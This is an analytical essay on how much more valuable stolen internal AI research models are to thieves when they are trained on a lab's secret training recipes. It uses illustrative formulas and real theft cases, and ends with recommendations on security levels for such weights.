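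The value of a stolen research insight depends heavily on who has it. For example, someone who had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would have had no model to deploy. But if they had the computing power, data and engineers to train language models, they could have made every one they trained afterwards much more usable. A thief without these resources might have had to sell the insight to someone better equipped.

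An internal research model could provide both kinds of value. The thief could start using the invented company's model on the first day, and later use the 45% figure in a pretraining run. But any leading model can now do some AI research, so ordinary frontier weights also help a thief build better models. The premium is only the additional help the research model provides.

### The case for internal models as targets

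Several writers on AI security think spies will particularly target unreleased models. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article on the national-security site The Cipher Brief, describes the theft of these models as the real risk to US interests. It counts specialised models for AI research among the most valuable targets, because China could use them to develop its own next generation of models.

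*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) calls internal systems "a prime target for theft" and notes that companies use their most powerful models for months before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

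Acharya and Delaney's report and the Cipher Brief article aren't independent sources. The report comes from IAPS, a think tank, and IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists the article among the institute's own work. The main reason for concern in both is that internal models are more capable than public ones, which would be true even if the models had learned nothing about how their developers made them.

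### Has the thief already taken the secrets?

Banerjee raised the main objection to the idea that recipes make research weights more valuable to a spy, which is that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets by easier routes. Several known cases support this objection.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a staff discussion forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

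Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI in July 2026 and reached an internal code repository less than 72 hours after they began investigating the first flaw, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). They avoided looking at sensitive material and proposed one harmless change to prove they had got in. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who said the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". A spy with the same access could have copied those secrets without stealing any weights.

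Insiders can take secrets too. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had founded an AI company in China.

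A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August a judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, but Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

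Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but he kept it up for almost a year. Prosecutors described the theft of chip designs and data-centre systems rather than training recipes, so the case is better evidence of how easily an insider can take secrets than of which secrets insiders take.

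Staff can also leave with recipes in their heads. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage points out that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise what they know is secret. The experts they consulted thought even the least capable attackers could exploit this.

A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights found that the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had already leaked permanently. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside vendor, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic had found no sign of a breach in its own systems, and the reports don't mention stolen weights.

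Public cases are a biased sample, since spy agencies don't announce their successes. But they fit the objection fairly well, because secrets are in many more places than weights are.

### What a model offers that stolen documents don't

Each of these intruders reached only part of a lab's knowledge, such as one staff forum or one engineer's documents. A model trained on all of a lab's records could combine those parts.

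Some labs may eventually keep those parts separate on purpose. At level 4 of RAND's five security levels for insights, encryption separates the compartments so no single insider can collect a complete set. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. If the invented company divided its recipes equally among ten compartments, a spy in one of them would get at most a tenth of the recipes. A model trained on all ten might reveal 40%.

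Some recipes also work only when combined with others. The pretraining team may know that the company raises code to 45% of the training data, while another team knows how the company filters that code. A spy who learned only the percentage might apply it to much worse data.

A thief can also ask a stolen model follow-up questions. A stolen memo may not explain why the company chose 45% over 60%, or what to do with a smaller collection of code. A human source could explain, at least within their own field, but every contact risks exposing them. The thief can question the model thousands of times on a computer that the company can't monitor. The model may make up some of its answers, so questioning it helps most if the thief can check them.

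The recipes would be most useful to a thief who stole only the weights. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model, and someone in that position might never have seen the developer's documents. Once the weights are online, people who have never spied on the lab can download them, and most of the recipes might be new to them.

### How quickly recipes lose their value

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may do so for years.

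By one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year out of date would need almost three times as much computing power for the same performance. Individual recipes don't necessarily lose their value this fast, because new methods often build on old ones. The transformer, for example, is still in use after nine years.

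As an illustration, suppose a set of recipes does lose half its value every eight months. Then

share still current = 0.5^(age in months ÷ 8)

This leaves the recipes with 59% of their value after six months, 35% after a year and 21% after 18 months. They start to age before the theft. Suppose the company collects its notes in January and finishes training the model in March. If a thief steals the model in June and needs until September to extract and test the recipes, they will be eight months old and have lost half their value.

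Rivals also find the same methods independently. Brundage notes that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1 to produce longer and more useful reasoning, much as OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier. RAND cites reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and copy. It is harder to detect from outside when a developer introduces code data during training, so a rival might take longer to discover it.

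Freely available models limit the value of both kinds of stolen weights. Suppose the best free model is three months behind the best public closed models. An internal model could be further ahead. If its developer had kept it private for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the thief's lead over people using free models might be about four and a half months.

The recipes could lose value more slowly than the model itself. If so, they would make up a growing share of what the stolen file is worth.

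### Estimating the premium

The recipe premium, as a share of what the full set of recipes would be worth to someone who had none of them and could use them all, is

premium = share recovered and trusted × share not already held × share the thief can use × share still current

The shares are measured by value, so one important recipe can count for more than a hundred trivial ones. Each share applies to the recipes left after the previous steps.

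All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the thief recovers and trusts 40% of the recipes. Of those, 30% are new to the thief, half of the new ones are usable by the thief, and 60% of the usable ones are still current. The premium is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3.6% of the full set. If the full set would save a year of research, the premium is worth about 13 days of research. If 90% of the recovered recipes were new to the thief, the premium would be 10.8%, or about 39 days.

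How much more research weights are worth than ordinary frontier weights depends on the value of the full set of recipes. If the full set is worth twice as much as the ordinary weights, a 3.6% premium makes the research weights 7% more valuable, and a 10.8% premium makes them 22% more valuable. If it is worth ten times as much, the increases are 36% and 108%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to value particular insights, so there is little basis for choosing between these cases. The calculation also leaves out any extra research skill the model gained from its private training.

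The premium varies with the thief:

| Thief | Recovered and trusted | Not already held | Can use | Still current | Premium | Premium if the lowest share rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company | 40% | 50% | 80% | 60% | 9.6% | 24% |
| State with an AI programme and spies in the lab | 40% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 3.6% | 12% |
| State without an AI programme | 40% | 90% | 5% | 60% | 1.1% | 21.6% |

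Because the shares multiply, the lowest one limits the premium most. For the rival company, that is the share it can recover and trust. It has the computing power and staff to use most recipes, so refusals, made-up answers and planted falsehoods would be its main obstacles. It would also run a legal risk that a spy agency wouldn't. The US government sanctioned Ding's company and four related entities in October 2026 (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

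For the state with an AI programme, the extra value of research weights over ordinary frontier weights depends most on how much its spies have already taken from the lab. If the lab had caught them early and 90% of the recipes recovered from the weights were new to the state, that extra value would triple. Protecting documents better therefore makes research weights a more attractive target.

The state without an AI programme could still run the stolen model, but would have little use for the recipes. It might pass them to an ally that could use half of them. If 90% of the recipes were also new to the ally, the premium would be 10.8%.

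The shares can also affect each other. The easiest recipes to recover are probably the ones the company mentions most often, which spies or former staff have likely already passed on. If only 15% of what the state with an AI programme recovers is new, its premium falls from 3.6% to 1.8%. But a thief who already knows many recipes can use them to check the model's answers. If that raises the share recovered and trusted from 40% to 70%, the premium rises from 3.6% to 6.3%.

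### How strictly should a lab guard these weights?

RAND has one set of security levels for weights and another for insights, so a company can protect the two differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that chooses level 4 for its weights, which would stop most operations by leading state hackers, and level 2 for its insights, which would stop most opportunistic professionals. The levels aren't fully separate, because protecting insights also means suitably protecting the underlying models.

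Training on secrets ties the two sets of levels more closely together. A cautious rule would be

level for the weights = the higher of the level the model's abilities require and the level its most sensitive training secret requires

Suppose a research model is still mediocre, so level 2 security would be enough for its abilities and for the routine notes in its training data. If the company also trains it on one memo that needs level 4, the whole model needs level 4. The company could pay for that, or keep the memo in a searchable store instead and leave the model at level 2.

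Even this rule could set the level too low. Each of the 400 experiment logs might need only level 2, even if together they reveal a recipe that needs level 4. Whoever sets the level has to consider what a model could infer from the whole collection.

The rule could also be too strict if the model retains little of the memo. But a company's failure to extract a recipe is weak evidence that a thief would fail too, so the company would need to test thoroughly before relaxing the protection.

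Guarding the weights more strictly than the memo does little to protect the recipe. If 200 staff have the memo on laptops protected at level 2, a spy can try to steal it from one of those laptops. The model's abilities might still justify protecting the weights at a higher level.

Strict protection is easier for weights than for documents and conversations. Level 4 security for insights involves soundproof rooms, strict travel policies and remote work only from approved places. Weights take up terabytes, and Brundage points out that almost nobody needs direct access to the file, even among the company's own researchers. A lab can therefore let people use the model while limiting how much data leaves the datacentre. He expects protecting most algorithmic secrets to cost too much, and would rather concentrate on weights, including any "trained on very sensitive data".

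Guarding the file doesn't stop the model's users from learning its secrets. Under RAND's level 2 for insights, a company should review any plan to train a model on highly sensitive insights, keep the model inside the same security boundary as the insights, and make sure its outputs don't carry them outside. In the invented company, only people allowed to read the pretraining team's memos could then use a model trained on them. Under level 4, compartments should also share as little as possible, which would be hard to do if one model were trained on every team's notes.

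Labs may not be ready to protect research weights from states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a co-author of Delaney and colleagues' paper, puts leading AI companies at roughly RAND's security level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. The essay proposes that companies list all their internal models, including those built for AI research, and protect the riskier ones against at least standard operations by leading state hackers.

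Such a list could also record which sensitive documents each model has trained on. It would need to include later versions, because a fine-tuned or distilled copy could contain the recipes too.

The company could lower the level as the recipes age. If they lose half their value every eight months, only an eighth of that value is left after two years. Any case for keeping the old model at level 4 would then depend mostly on what the model can do.
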